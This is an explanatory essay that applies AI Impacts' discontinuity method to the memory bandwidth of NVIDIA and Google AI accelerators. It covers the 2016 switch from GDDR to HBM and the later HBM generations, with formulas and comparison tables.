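# Whether the memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown smoothly or in steps

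## What memory bandwidth is and how a jump in progress is measured

Memory bandwidth is the most data a processor can move to or from its main memory in one second. Manufacturers of AI chips quote it in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s). It directly affects how fast a language model answers, because the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's stored numbers again for every token. Engineers call this phase decoding. A chip with faster memory can often decode faster even if its arithmetic is no faster.

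A finished chip has a fixed memory bandwidth, so the record rises only when a company releases a new chip. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has sold processors for data centres since 2007, and in 2016 it moved its top model to a different kind of memory. A growth curve drawn through the resulting points gives a different impression of how hardware improves than the gaps between them do. The difference matters to people who study the future of AI, because they disagree about whether its abilities will grow gradually or suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group which studies such questions, has collected historical cases of sudden technological progress to inform that dispute. Its method for measuring a jump works for memory chips as well as for ships and bridges.

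### What an accelerator does with its memory

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed to draw images, but some are other types, such as Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. An accelerator has thousands of small circuits that do this at the same time. Its arithmetic speed is usually measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition.

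Many of the numbers a chip computes with are the model's weights, the values set during training, and there are far too many to keep next to the arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA's whitepaper on the P100, its top data-centre GPU of 2016, lists 4 MB of shared cache on the processor and 16 GB of main memory outside it, about four thousand times as much. Cerebras and Groq tried to use on-chip memory alone. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recount that language models soon became too large for it and that both companies later had to add external memory.

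The weights sit in separate memory dies and travel to the processor when it needs them. Moving them takes energy as well as time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory at roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

Three quantities limit what an accelerator can do, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind. Memory capacity, in GB, determines whether the data fit at all. Memory bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read them, and FLOP/s how quickly it can calculate with them. The time for a piece of work then follows from two divisions:

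arithmetic time = operations ÷ FLOP/s

transfer time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

A chip can usually calculate and fetch at once, so the longer of the two times is a fair estimate of the whole.

NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, can spend far longer reading memory than calculating when it runs a small model. It performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s. Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits each. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads all 16 GB, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds. It also does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations, which take about 0.016 milliseconds. Reading therefore takes about 300 times as long as calculating. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight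 for more calculations every time it reads it. Memory capacity is a separate limit. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 needs 140 GB, so an H100 with 80 GB cannot hold it, however fast its memory.

### GDDR, HBM and the bandwidth formula

GDDR is graphics memory in separate packages soldered onto the circuit board around the processor. Each package has few data wires, but each wire runs at very high speed. The newest version, GDDR7, reaches up to 192 GB/s per package, according to JEDEC, the industry body that publishes memory standards. A GDDR7 package has 32 data wires, so each carries up to 48 gigabits per second.

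High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) instead uses many wires, each running at a modest speed. The manufacturer stacks several memory dies, links them with vertical connections through the silicon, and places the stack beside the processor on an interposer, a thin silicon base that carries the wiring between them. These wires are so short and fine that one stack can have a thousand or more. HBM costs more than GDDR, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between the two as a trade-off between performance and expense.

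The memory bandwidth of an accelerator with HBM is a simple product:

bandwidth (GB/s) = number of stacks × data wires per stack × data rate per pin (Gbit/s) ÷ 8

The data rate per pin is the number of bits that one wire carries each second, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. The P100 has four stacks with 1,024 data wires each, and every wire carries about 1.4 Gbit/s. That gives 4 × 1,024 × 1.4 ÷ 8, or 717 GB/s. NVIDIA announced 720 GB/s, and the news site AnandTech calculated the 1.4 Gbit/s from that figure. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 732 GB/s, which corresponds to 1.43 Gbit/s per wire. Differences of this size are common in chip specifications and too small to affect the question of whether bandwidth jumped.

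The same formula holds for GDDR, with packages in place of stacks. One stack on the P100 supplies 180 GB/s, close to the 192 GB/s of a single GDDR7 package, but it sends data over 32 times as many wires.

All these figures are theoretical peaks, and real programs get less bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues use peaks because no benchmark covers every chip since 2007, and peaks allow like-for-like comparison.

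The formula gives a reason to expect uneven growth. Engineers can raise the data rate per pin by small amounts from one product to the next, but they can only add whole stacks, and going from four to five adds 25%. The number of wires per stack is even less flexible because the industry standard fixes it. In Ma and Patterson's overview of HBM generations, it stays at 1,024 from 2013 until it doubles with HBM4 in 2026.

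### How many years early

A product's step is its memory bandwidth divided by that of the previous product in the same series. Whether a step is unusual depends on how much time passed between the two products. If bandwidth normally doubles every three years, a doubling after six months is surprising, but the same step after six years is not.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures every jump in years. It extends the past trend beyond the last known value and works out when the trend would have reached the new value. The size of the jump is the difference between that date and the actual one. The investigation's worked example uses a straight-line trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years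 have passed, so the new value is 95 years ahead of the trend.

Memory bandwidth grows by percentages rather than by fixed amounts, so it needs the exponential version. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*) to the power *t*. Setting that equal to the step and solving for *t* gives the years of progress in the step, from which one subtracts the years that actually went by:

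years ahead = ln(new ÷ old) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) − years elapsed

AI Impacts calls a value a discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of trend, and a large discontinuity if it is at least one hundred years ahead.

Several rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* affect the result. The group computes the past growth rate as the average between an earlier point and the last point before the new one, without fitting a line through the points in between. Researchers choose where that period starts and judge whether the trend is linear or exponential. If progress speeds up, they still compare the first fast value with the old trend, and they adopt a steeper trend only after two fast values in a row. They leave out points with fewer than two predecessors because there is no trend to compare them with. The formula subtracts the elapsed years, so the method records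 no jump when a quantity stands still for a long time and then catches up with its old trend all at once.

The researchers also judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much, since almost any new value will miss a line drawn through few or scattered points by some distance. They call a jump "robust" only if it passes this second test. Their choice of curve can matter even more. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was some 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in ship size. But naval ships of the period had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that gets ever steeper as it approaches a certain date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

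### Why the growth rate of the series decides the verdict

An exponential is the natural choice of curve for computer chips, so the most important number is the growth rate, which varies widely with what is measured. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential curves to NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. They found that memory bandwidth grew by 29.6% a year, memory bandwidth per dollar of launch price by only 5.6%, and arithmetic speed on 16-bit numbers by 68.7%.

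At 29.6% a year, ten years of growth multiply bandwidth by about 13 (1.296^10). A new chip therefore counts as a discontinuity only if its bandwidth is at least about 13 times what the trend predicts for its release date. If it comes out two years after its predecessor, it needs about 22 times the predecessor's bandwidth, because the trend would have added 68% by then. At 5.6% a year, ten years of growth multiply bandwidth by about 1.7, so a chip needs only about 1.7 times its predicted bandwidth to count.

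| Series (NVIDIA's best GPU per year) | Annual growth | Excess over predicted value needed for ten years ahead | A doubling two years after the last chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 1.7-fold | 10.7 years ahead |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 13-fold | 0.7 years ahead |
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 68.7% | 187-fold | 0.7 years behind |

The last column applies the formula to a doubling over two years in each of three quantities. That doubling is a discontinuity in bandwidth per dollar, slightly faster than the trend in bandwidth, and slower than the trend in arithmetic speed.

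A large discontinuity is a jump equal to one hundred years of growth at the previous rate. At 5.6% a year, that is a factor of about 230, which is hard to imagine in a single product. At 29.6% a year, it is a factor of about 180 billion.

The ten-year threshold can miss large jumps in a fast-growing series. Engineers would find a chip with five times the predicted bandwidth remarkable, but it would be only about six years ahead of the trend and would not count as a discontinuity. Finding no discontinuity in memory bandwidth is therefore weak evidence that it grows evenly. In a slow-growing series, the threshold can count jumps that involve no technical advance. If a seller halves the price of an unchanged chip, its bandwidth per dollar doubles, and two years after the last data point that would count as a discontinuity.

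The threshold is even stricter when the record is short. NVIDIA's series was nine years old when the P100 came out, so to be ten years ahead of the trend, the chip had to deliver more proportional growth in one step than the series had seen in its whole history. AI Impacts devised its thresholds for records that often go back a century or more, where ten years is a small fraction of the total.

The rates in the table also differ from those that AI Impacts would use, because Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted them over the whole period. They therefore include growth that came after a given chip, whereas a chip from 2016 has to be judged against the growth rate up to 2016. Measuring years ahead of trend is still useful for jumps well below the threshold, because a value that arrives two or three years early matters to anyone planning a data centre.

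### Three meanings of "smooth"

People may mean any of three things when they call a trend smooth, and a series of chips can have one of these properties without the others.

The first is a close fit to an exponential. Exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, and the fit is measured by how far individual chips lie above or below that line. A lasting change in the growth rate bends the line, which spoils the fit even if no single chip stands out. Grace treats such changes separately from jumps, but notes that the two often occur together. When physicists found a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, for example, one material was far ahead of the old trend, and progress was also much faster afterward than before.

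A trend can also be smooth in the much weaker sense that it contains no single large jump, which is what the ten-year threshold tests. If the bandwidth trend is 29.6% a year and a chip quadruples its predecessor's bandwidth after twelve months, that chip has three times the predicted value. This puts it far off the trend line but only about four years ahead of trend, which is below the threshold.

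The third meaning is regular timing, or whether improvements arrive at even intervals. Suppose that on the same 29.6% trend no better chip appears for five years, and then one arrives with 3.7 times the old bandwidth. That chip is exactly on the trend line, so neither the fit nor the ten-year test would show anything unusual, even though customers went five years without progress. Improvements can also arrive at even intervals but vary in size. A company could release a chip every two years and alternate between gains of 10% and 156%. Its bandwidth would still grow by about 29.6% a year on average, but each chip with the larger gain would be about a year and a half ahead of the trend extended from the previous chip.

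## The switch from GDDR to stacked memory in 2016

From 2007 to 2015, every data-centre processor NVIDIA sold used GDDR memory. In April 2016 the company announced the P100, its first GPU with HBM, which has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of any single GPU it had previously sold for data centres. No earlier single-GPU board had beaten its predecessor by more than about 40%, so the P100 is an obvious place to look for a discontinuity.

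### NVIDIA's boards before the switch

The series starts in June 2007 with the C870, which The Register (2007) called partly a rebranding of a GeForce gaming card. Its memory bandwidth was 76.8 GB/s over 384 data wires. Its memory clock was 800 MHz (NVIDIA, 2008), and GDDR3 sends two bits per wire per clock cycle, so each wire carried 1.6 Gbit/s. The C1060 kept the same clock but had 512 wires (NVIDIA, *Tesla C1060 Computing Processor Board*, 2008). The next boards went back to 384 wires but used GDDR5, a faster version of the memory, and reached 144 GB/s (NVIDIA, 2010). The M2090 followed in May 2011 with 178 GB/s (Feldman, 2011). The figures for 2012 and 2013 come from an NVIDIA datasheet (2013).

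Some boards carry two or four GPUs, and NVIDIA often advertised the sum of their bandwidths. The table separates the two figures.

| Board | Year | GPUs on board | Data wires per GPU | Data rate per pin (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth per GPU (GB/s) | Board total (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C870 | 2007 | 1 | 384 | 1.6 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| C1060 | 2008 | 1 | 512 | 1.6 | 102 | 102 |
| C2050, C2070 | 2010 | 1 | 384 | 3.0 | 144 | 144 |
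| M2090 | 2011 | 1 | 384 | 3.7 | 178 | 178 |
| K10 | 2012 | **2** | 256 | 5.0 | 160 | 320 |
| K20X | 2012 | 1 | 384 | 5.2 | 250 | 250 |
| K40 | 2013 | 1 | 384 | 6.0 | 288 | 288 |
| K80 | 2014 | **2** | 384 | 5.0 | 240 | 480 |
| M40 | 2015 | 1 | 384 | 6.0 | 288 | 288 |
| M10 | 2016 | **4** | 128 | 5.2 | 83 | 333 |
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 4,096 | 1.43 | 732 | 732 |

The C870 and the M40 have the same number of data wires, so the M40's bandwidth is 3.75 times as high only because each wire runs 3.75 times as fast. By 2013 the gains from faster wires were shrinking, and the M40 came out two years after the K40 with no more bandwidth.

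### Why GDDR was running out of room

NVIDIA could have tried to raise the data rate per wire further, but GDDR5 reached at most 8 Gbit/s, a third more than the K40 used. The signals cross several centimetres of circuit board, and at higher rates the receiver has less time to read each bit, so reflections and interference from neighbouring wires cause more errors. Engineers can counter this with stronger transmitters and with circuits that clean up the signal at the receiver, but both use power.

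The alternative was to add wires. Reaching 732 GB/s at 6 Gbit/s per wire would take 976 data wires. A GDDR5 package has 32, so the board would need 31 packages, compared with 12 for 384 wires. All of them have to sit close to the processor, and board designers have to match the lengths of the wires so that bits sent together arrive together. The processor also needs a contact and a transmitter for every wire, and space for them along its edges is limited. As of 2025, NVIDIA has never given a GPU with GDDR more than 512 data wires.

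Power was also a limit. *Pascal GPU with NVLink*, a presentation by the NVIDIA engineers Danskin and Foley, puts the bandwidth of HBM at three times that of GDDR5 for the same power. Matching the P100's bandwidth with GDDR5 would therefore have taken about three times as much power for the memory, in a module limited to 300 watts in total.

### How a stack provides 1,024 wires

To build an HBM stack, the manufacturer thins the memory dies, etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. Tiny solder bumps join the vias of one die to those of the next, so data from the top die can travel straight down through the dies below it. In a stack of four, each die supplies two channels of 128 data wires, which makes 1,024 wires in total. A base die at the bottom contains the circuits that exchange signals with the processor.

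The contacts under the stack are only tens of micrometres apart, much too close for a circuit board, but the manufacturer can make wires fine enough to connect them on the interposer, using the same techniques as for chips. Because these wires run only a few millimetres to the processor, they take little energy to switch, and at a low data rate they need only small, simple transmitters, so thousands of transmitters fit along the processor's edges. The circuit board underneath no longer carries memory traffic.

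The P100 has 10.7 times as many data wires as the M40, and each runs at slightly less than a quarter of the speed, which together produce the 2.5-fold step in bandwidth. NVIDIA also sold a cheaper version with three stacks in use. *Tesla P100 PCIe GPU Accelerator* lists 3,072 wires and 549 GB/s for this version, exactly a quarter less than the full version.

Stacking also saves space. According to Danskin and Foley, HBM fits four to eight times as much memory into a given area as GDDR5, and the whole P100 module has 37% of the area of a K40 board. The drawbacks are the cost of a large interposer, the risk that one bad stack ruins a package containing an expensive processor, and, at first, a fairly small capacity.

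Stacked memory was already in use before 2016. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in graphics chips, had started work on HBM in 2008. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013, and JEDEC published the standard the same year. AMD's Fury X, a graphics card for gamers, became the first product with HBM in June 2015. PC Gamer's *Nvidia drops the Pascal bomb as a Tesla P100* gives 1.0 Gbit/s per wire for AMD's chip, which comes to 512 GB/s across 4,096 wires. The P100 used the second generation, HBM2, which carried data faster on each wire.

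The first generation of HBM gained little over the best GDDR5. In the same month as the Fury X, AMD released the R9 390X, a GDDR5 card with 512 wires and 384 GB/s. The Fury X, which used HBM, had only a third more bandwidth.

### How far ahead of trend the P100 was

The answer depends on which earlier product counts as the P100's predecessor. The K40 is the natural choice for a single GPU because, among NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, it set the record that the P100 broke. Between June 2007 and November 2013, bandwidth rose from 76.8 to 288 GB/s, or 22.9% a year. The P100 came 2.4 years after the K40, so the formula gives:

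years ahead = ln(732 ÷ 288) ÷ ln(1.229) − 2.4 = 4.5 − 2.4 = 2.1

The trend would have reached about 471 GB/s by April 2016, and the P100 had 1.55 times that.

| Predecessor | Its bandwidth (GB/s) | Trend growth per year | P100's step | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (November 2013) | 288 | 22.9% | 2.54 | 2.1 |
| M40 (November 2015) | 288 | 17.0% | 2.54 | 5.5 |
| K80, both GPUs (November 2014) | 480 | 28.0% | 1.53 | 0.3 |
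| Fury X (June 2015) | 512 | 21.4% | 1.43 | 1.1 |

The trends for NVIDIA's boards start with the C870. The trend for the best GPU from any maker leaves out cards with two GPUs and starts with AMD's Radeon HD 2900 XT, a gaming card from May 2007 with 106 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

Using the M40 as the last point gives the highest figure because it had no more bandwidth than the K40. Those two years without growth lower the trend to 17% a year, and the P100's whole gain then appears to come in five months. AI Impacts' rule is to measure growth up to the last point before the new one, which gives this result if every product counts as a point. If only records count, the result is 2.1 years. That seems the fairer description, since the M40's bandwidth reflects NVIDIA's release schedule more than what memory could do in 2015.

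The P100 was almost exactly on trend when compared with the K80, a board with two GPUs. NVIDIA's *Tesla K80 GPU Accelerator* gives 480 GB/s as the board's cumulative bandwidth, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists its memory as two separate 384-bit interfaces. Each GPU could read only its own half of the memory at full speed, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the link between the GPUs was relatively slow. A program that split its data evenly could use the full 480 GB/s, as long as the halves seldom had to exchange results. The P100 was an ordinary improvement for such programs, but it gave a program that ran on one GPU three times the bandwidth it had on a K80.

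In NVIDIA's data-centre products, the move to HBM brought a single jump in bandwidth. Across all graphics chips, the increase came in two smaller steps by different companies, because the Fury X had made part of the jump ten months earlier.

The release date matters less than the choice of predecessor. Microway's *In-Depth Comparison of NVIDIA Tesla “Pascal” GPU Accelerators* dates the first shipments of this generation to September 2016. Counting from then rather than from the announcement reduces each figure by about five months and puts the P100 very slightly behind the K80's trend.

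All the results fall well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. To be ten years ahead of the K40's trend, the P100 would have needed about 3.7 TB/s of bandwidth, more than the H100 had in 2022.

### Two published comparisons

Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the size of the step differently. They compare the P100 with the M10, which they list as the fastest GDDR board of the previous generation at 332.8 GB/s, and conclude that HBM more than doubled the top bandwidth. However, 332.8 GB/s is the combined bandwidth of the M10's four GPUs. NVIDIA's *Tesla M10 Product Brief* (2016) gives the bandwidth as "83 GB/s ×4", with 128 data wires for each GPU. At 5.2 Gbit/s per wire, each GPU gets 83.2 GB/s, a quarter of the listed figure.

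Their method is consistent, because they treat every board with several GPUs as one logical GPU. But the M10 is a poor baseline for a change in memory technology. NVIDIA designed it to run virtual desktops for up to 64 office users, and each of its GPUs has barely more bandwidth than the C870 of 2007. Its product brief also dates from June 2016, two months after NVIDIA announced the P100. For a single GPU, the right comparison is the M40, which makes the step a factor of 2.5. For whole boards, it is the K80, which belongs to an older generation but had more total bandwidth than the M10. The step is then only a factor of 1.5.

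NVIDIA's marketing gives a larger increase than its specifications. In a technical overview of the P100, NVIDIA claims three times the bandwidth of the K40 and M40, but its comparison table for developers lists 288 GB/s for both older boards and 732 GB/s for the P100, which is about 2.5 times as much. Error correction may explain part of the difference. HBM2 has built-in space for the extra bits that detect and repair memory errors. GDDR5 does not, so a K40 with error correction switched on has to store and fetch those bits alongside the data. For the claim to hold, this would have to use about a sixth of the K40's bandwidth.

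### A far larger step at Google

Google's TPUs switched to stacked memory at about the same time, with a much bigger jump in bandwidth. The first TPU, which Google began using in its data centres in 2015, had DDR3, the memory used in ordinary servers, with a bandwidth of about 34 GB/s. The second, announced in May 2017, had HBM with a bandwidth of 600 to 700 GB/s, depending on the Google publication. Bandwidth therefore grew by a factor of 18 to 21 in about two years.

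The second TPU has only one predecessor, so there is no earlier TPU trend to compare it with, and AI Impacts' rules would exclude it. If the trend is assumed to match the 22.9% growth rate of NVIDIA's boards, the second TPU would be about 12 to 13 years ahead of trend, which would pass the threshold for a discontinuity.

This jump was large almost entirely because it started from a low point. In 2015 the first TPU had less than half the bandwidth that NVIDIA's C870 had offered eight years earlier. The second TPU still had slightly less bandwidth than the P100, which was already a year old. Google had caught up with the rest of the industry in one product. That was a real jump for its customers and engineers, but it did not raise the highest bandwidth available anywhere.

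### What GDDR achieved after 2016

GDDR kept improving after HBM arrived, because makers of gaming cards still wanted cheaper memory. The data rate per wire rose from 8 Gbit/s in GDDR5 to 10–11 Gbit/s in the GDDR5X cards of 2016 and 2017, and to 14 Gbit/s in the GDDR6 cards of 2018. GDDR6X, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, uses four voltage levels instead of two, so each pulse carries two bits, and it reached about 20 Gbit/s. GDDR7 uses three levels. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card from January 2025, runs 512 wires of GDDR7 at 28 Gbit/s each, which gives 1,792 GB/s.

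These cards can be used to estimate how many years GDDR trails HBM. The table lists four GPUs with HBM and, for each, the first single-GPU card with GDDR that matched its memory bandwidth.

| GPU with HBM | Bandwidth (GB/s) | First GDDR card to match it | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fury X (June 2015) | 512 | Titan Xp, 548 GB/s (April 2017) | 1.8 |
| P100 (April 2016) | 732 | RTX 3080, 760 GB/s (September 2020) | 4.5 |
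| V100 (May 2017) | 900 | RTX 3090, 936 GB/s (September 2020) | 3.4 |
| A100 (May 2020) | 1,555 | RTX 5090, 1,792 GB/s (January 2025) | 4.7 |

Since the P100, GDDR boards have taken three to five years to match the bandwidth of boards with stacked memory. The fastest GDDR board in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data came out in 2025 and has 1,597 GB/s, roughly the same as the A100 from 2020. The delay is longer for the GDDR boards that NVIDIA sells for data centres. The A10, a GDDR6 board from 2021, has 600 GB/s according to NVIDIA, less than the P100 had five years earlier.

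Without HBM, the best AI chips of 2025 might have had about 1.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, close to what the best chips had in 2020. This estimate is probably too low, because the companies that now spend heavily on HBM would have spent some of that money on GDDR, and they could have put more GPUs on each board, as NVIDIA did with the K80. If HBM had failed, another kind of stacked memory might well have replaced GDDR a few years later. Micron, an American memory maker, had been working on a rival to HBM called Hybrid Memory Cube since at least 2011.

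### A higher level and faster growth

The switch to HBM gave bandwidth a one-time increase and also made it grow faster afterward. The gap between the best GPUs with GDDR and the best with HBM gives a rough idea of how much each effect contributed.

In August 2016 the fastest GDDR card with one GPU was NVIDIA's Titan X, with 480 GB/s, so the P100 had 1.5 times as much. By 2025 the highest HBM figure in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data was 7,700 GB/s, 4.3 times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090, so the ratio of HBM to GDDR bandwidth had grown by a factor of 2.8 since the switch. Over those years the best HBM bandwidth rose by about 30% a year and the best GDDR bandwidth by about 17%. Before the switch, the bandwidth of NVIDIA's single-GPU boards for data centres had grown by 23% a year up to the K40 and then had not grown for two years.

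Most of HBM's advantage thus built up gradually through faster growth, so a test for a sudden jump in 2016 would miss it. Stacked memory gave engineers new ways to raise bandwidth after GDDR5 had nearly exhausted the old ones. Higher spending by customers also contributed to the faster growth. By 2025, data-centre customers were willing to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a GPU, many times the price of a gaming card, and that paid for more memory hardware in each product.

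The proportions also depend on what counts as one GPU. NVIDIA's fastest processors of 2025 have two large dies, while the RTX 5090 has one. Per die, the gap in 2025 was only a factor of 2.1, and more than half of it (on a logarithmic scale) already existed in 2016. Counting the two dies together is reasonable because a fast link lets them work as a single processor, unlike the two GPUs on a K80.

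## From HBM2 to HBM4: where each later step came from

NVIDIA has used HBM in every top data-centre GPU since the P100. Between 2016 and 2026, the memory bandwidth of one GPU rose 26-fold, from 732 GB/s in the P100 to 19.2 TB/s in Rubin, the last of the eight products that followed it. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the previous generation, Blackwell (the B200 and B300). That increase is nearly as large as the one that came with the switch from GDDR to HBM, although Rubin still uses HBM.

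### Eight products after the P100

The table lists NVIDIA's rated bandwidth for the fastest version of each GPU and the date NVIDIA presented that GPU in full. The data rate per pin is calculated from the bandwidth formula.

| GPU | Announced | Memory | Stacks in use | Data wires per stack | Data rate per pin (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Step | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
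| P100 | April 2016 | HBM2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.43 | 732 | 2.54 | 2.1 |
| V100 | May 2017 | HBM2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.76 | 900 | 1.23 | −0.3 |
| A100 40 GB | May 2020 | HBM2 | 5 | 1,024 | 2.43 | 1,555 | 1.73 | −0.8 |
| A100 80 GB | November 2020 | HBM2E | 5 | 1,024 | 3.19 | 2,039 | 1.31 | 0.7 |
| H100 | March 2022 | HBM3 | 5 | 1,024 | 5.23 | 3,350 | 1.64 | 0.7 |
| H200 | November 2023 | HBM3E | 6 | 1,024 | 6.25 | 4,800 | 1.43 | −0.2 |
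| B200 | March 2024 | HBM3E | 8 | 1,024 | 7.81 | 8,000 | 1.67 | 1.7 |
| B300 | March 2025 | HBM3E | 8 | 1,024 | 7.81 | 8,000 | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | HBM4 | 8 | 2,048 | 9.38 | 19,200 | 2.40 | 1.4 |

The trend for each GPU runs from the C870 of 2007 to the fastest data-centre GPU that NVIDIA had announced before it. The trend grows by 23% a year for the P100 and by between 26% and 32% a year for the later chips. Rubin's trend ends with the B200 because the B300 was no faster.

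Four of the eight later GPUs were behind the trend and four were ahead of it. None was as far ahead as the P100, and none was close to the ten years ahead of trend that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

NVIDIA rates the B200's memory bandwidth at 8 TB/s in its large rack systems and 7.7 TB/s in servers with eight GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the lower value, which would make the B200's step 1.60 and Rubin's 2.49.

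### Stacks, wires and data rate

Bandwidth is the product of three quantities, so each step is the product of three ratios.

| GPU | Step | Factor from stacks | Factor from wires per stack | Factor from data rate per pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1.23 | 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| A100 40 GB | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.38 |
| A100 80 GB | 1.31 | 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| H100 | 1.64 | 1 | 1 | 1.64 |
| H200 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.19 |
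| B200 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.25 |
| B300 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rubin | 2.40 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 |
| P100 to Rubin | 26.2 | 2 | 2 | 6.56 |

The data rate per pin rose in every product that raised bandwidth, and it accounts for 58% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Its gains were uneven, ranging from 19% to 64%. HBM's wires were slow at first, which left plenty of room to speed them up. Each of Rubin's wires now carries more than 8 Gbit/s, the maximum for GDDR5.

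NVIDIA added stacks three times. Each stack needs its own stretch of the processor's edge and a larger interposer, so adding stacks can't raise bandwidth by small amounts. The A100 and H100 packages have room for six stacks, but NVIDIA used only five, probably so that it could sell packages with one faulty stack or memory controller. The H200 uses all six, and the extra stack raised bandwidth by 20% without a larger package.

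The increase from six stacks to eight came instead from adding a second processor die. The B200 has two dies that work as one GPU, with four stacks each. Its bandwidth per die is 4 TB/s, less than the 4.8 TB/s of the H200. Rubin also has four stacks per die, the same number as the P100 had in 2016, so the doubling of stacks over the decade came entirely from the second die. Bandwidth per die rose 13-fold, entirely because stacks had more wires and the wires were faster.

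The number of wires per stack changed only once in the ten years, and that change contributed as much to bandwidth growth as all the added stacks.

### Standards and the products that use them

Memory makers and processor designers have to agree on where the contacts under a stack are and what each one does. Neither side can change the number of wires alone, so it changes only when JEDEC writes a new standard, and often not even then. For HBM3, JEDEC divided the wires into 16 channels of 64 instead of HBM2's 8 channels of 128, but kept the total at 1,024.

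| Standard | Published by JEDEC | Data wires per stack | Highest data rate per pin (Gbit/s) | First NVIDIA data-centre GPU | Data rate it uses (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | January 2016 | 1,024 | 2.0 | P100 (April 2016) | 1.43 |
| HBM2E | early 2020 | 1,024 | 3.2 | A100 80 GB (November 2020) | 3.19 |
| HBM3 | January 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | H100 (March 2022) | 5.23 |
| HBM4 | April 2025 | 2,048 | 8.0 | Rubin (January 2026) | 9.38 |

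The data rate is much less rigid. JEDEC raised the limit for HBM2 to 2.4 Gbit/s in late 2018, before HBM2E increased it further. Memory makers then went beyond HBM3's 6.4 Gbit/s with a faster version, HBM3E. SK Hynix announced it at 8 Gbit/s in May 2023, Micron at 9.6 in July and Samsung at 9.8 in October. NVIDIA's chips run HBM3E below these rates, at slightly under HBM3's limit in the H200 and at 7.8 Gbit/s in the B200.

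The P100 came three months after the HBM2 standard and the H100 only two months after HBM3, which is too little time to design a GPU. Processor designers and memory makers develop their products while JEDEC is still finishing the text. SK Hynix, for example, announced in October 2021 that it had completed its first HBM3, three months before the standard came out. A published standard therefore gives little warning of a step, but drafts give more. In July 2024, eighteen months before NVIDIA presented Rubin, JEDEC released preliminary specifications for HBM4 that doubled the number of wires.

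### The V100's usable bandwidth

Programs on the V100 may have gained more bandwidth than the rated peaks show. In its whitepaper on the chip, NVIDIA claims the V100 delivers 1.5 times the memory bandwidth of the P100, although its rated peak is only 1.23 times as high. NVIDIA credits newer HBM2 from Samsung and a new memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes. It says these let many programs reach up to 95% of the peak.

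Memory loses time whenever it switches between reading and writing, opens a new row of cells or refreshes its contents. A better controller groups requests so that these delays happen less often. On the V100, 95% of peak bandwidth is 855 GB/s. If that is 1.5 times what the P100 delivered, the P100 reached about 570 GB/s, or 78% of its peak.

This is a manufacturer's claim about programs it selected. If it is right, and if earlier boards delivered about the same share of their peak as the P100, the V100 was half a year ahead of the trend in usable bandwidth rather than 0.3 years behind it. A chip that already reaches 95% of its peak can gain only about 5% more this way, so later increases had to come from a higher rated peak.

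### How refreshes divide a step

Designing a new processor takes years, while memory makers bring out faster stacks more often. So NVIDIA has sold the same processor again with better memory. The A100 80 GB has the same processor as the 40 GB version released six months earlier, and also has five memory stacks, but they are HBM2E. The H200 combines the H100's processor with HBM3E and a sixth stack.

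Leaving out these refreshes gives the step from each new processor to the next:

| Processors compared | Months between them | Full step | Divided by the refresh into | Years ahead of trend without the refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB to H100 | 22 | 2.15 | 1.31 × 1.64 | 1.4 |
| H100 to B200 | 24 | 2.39 | 1.43 × 1.67 | 1.4 |
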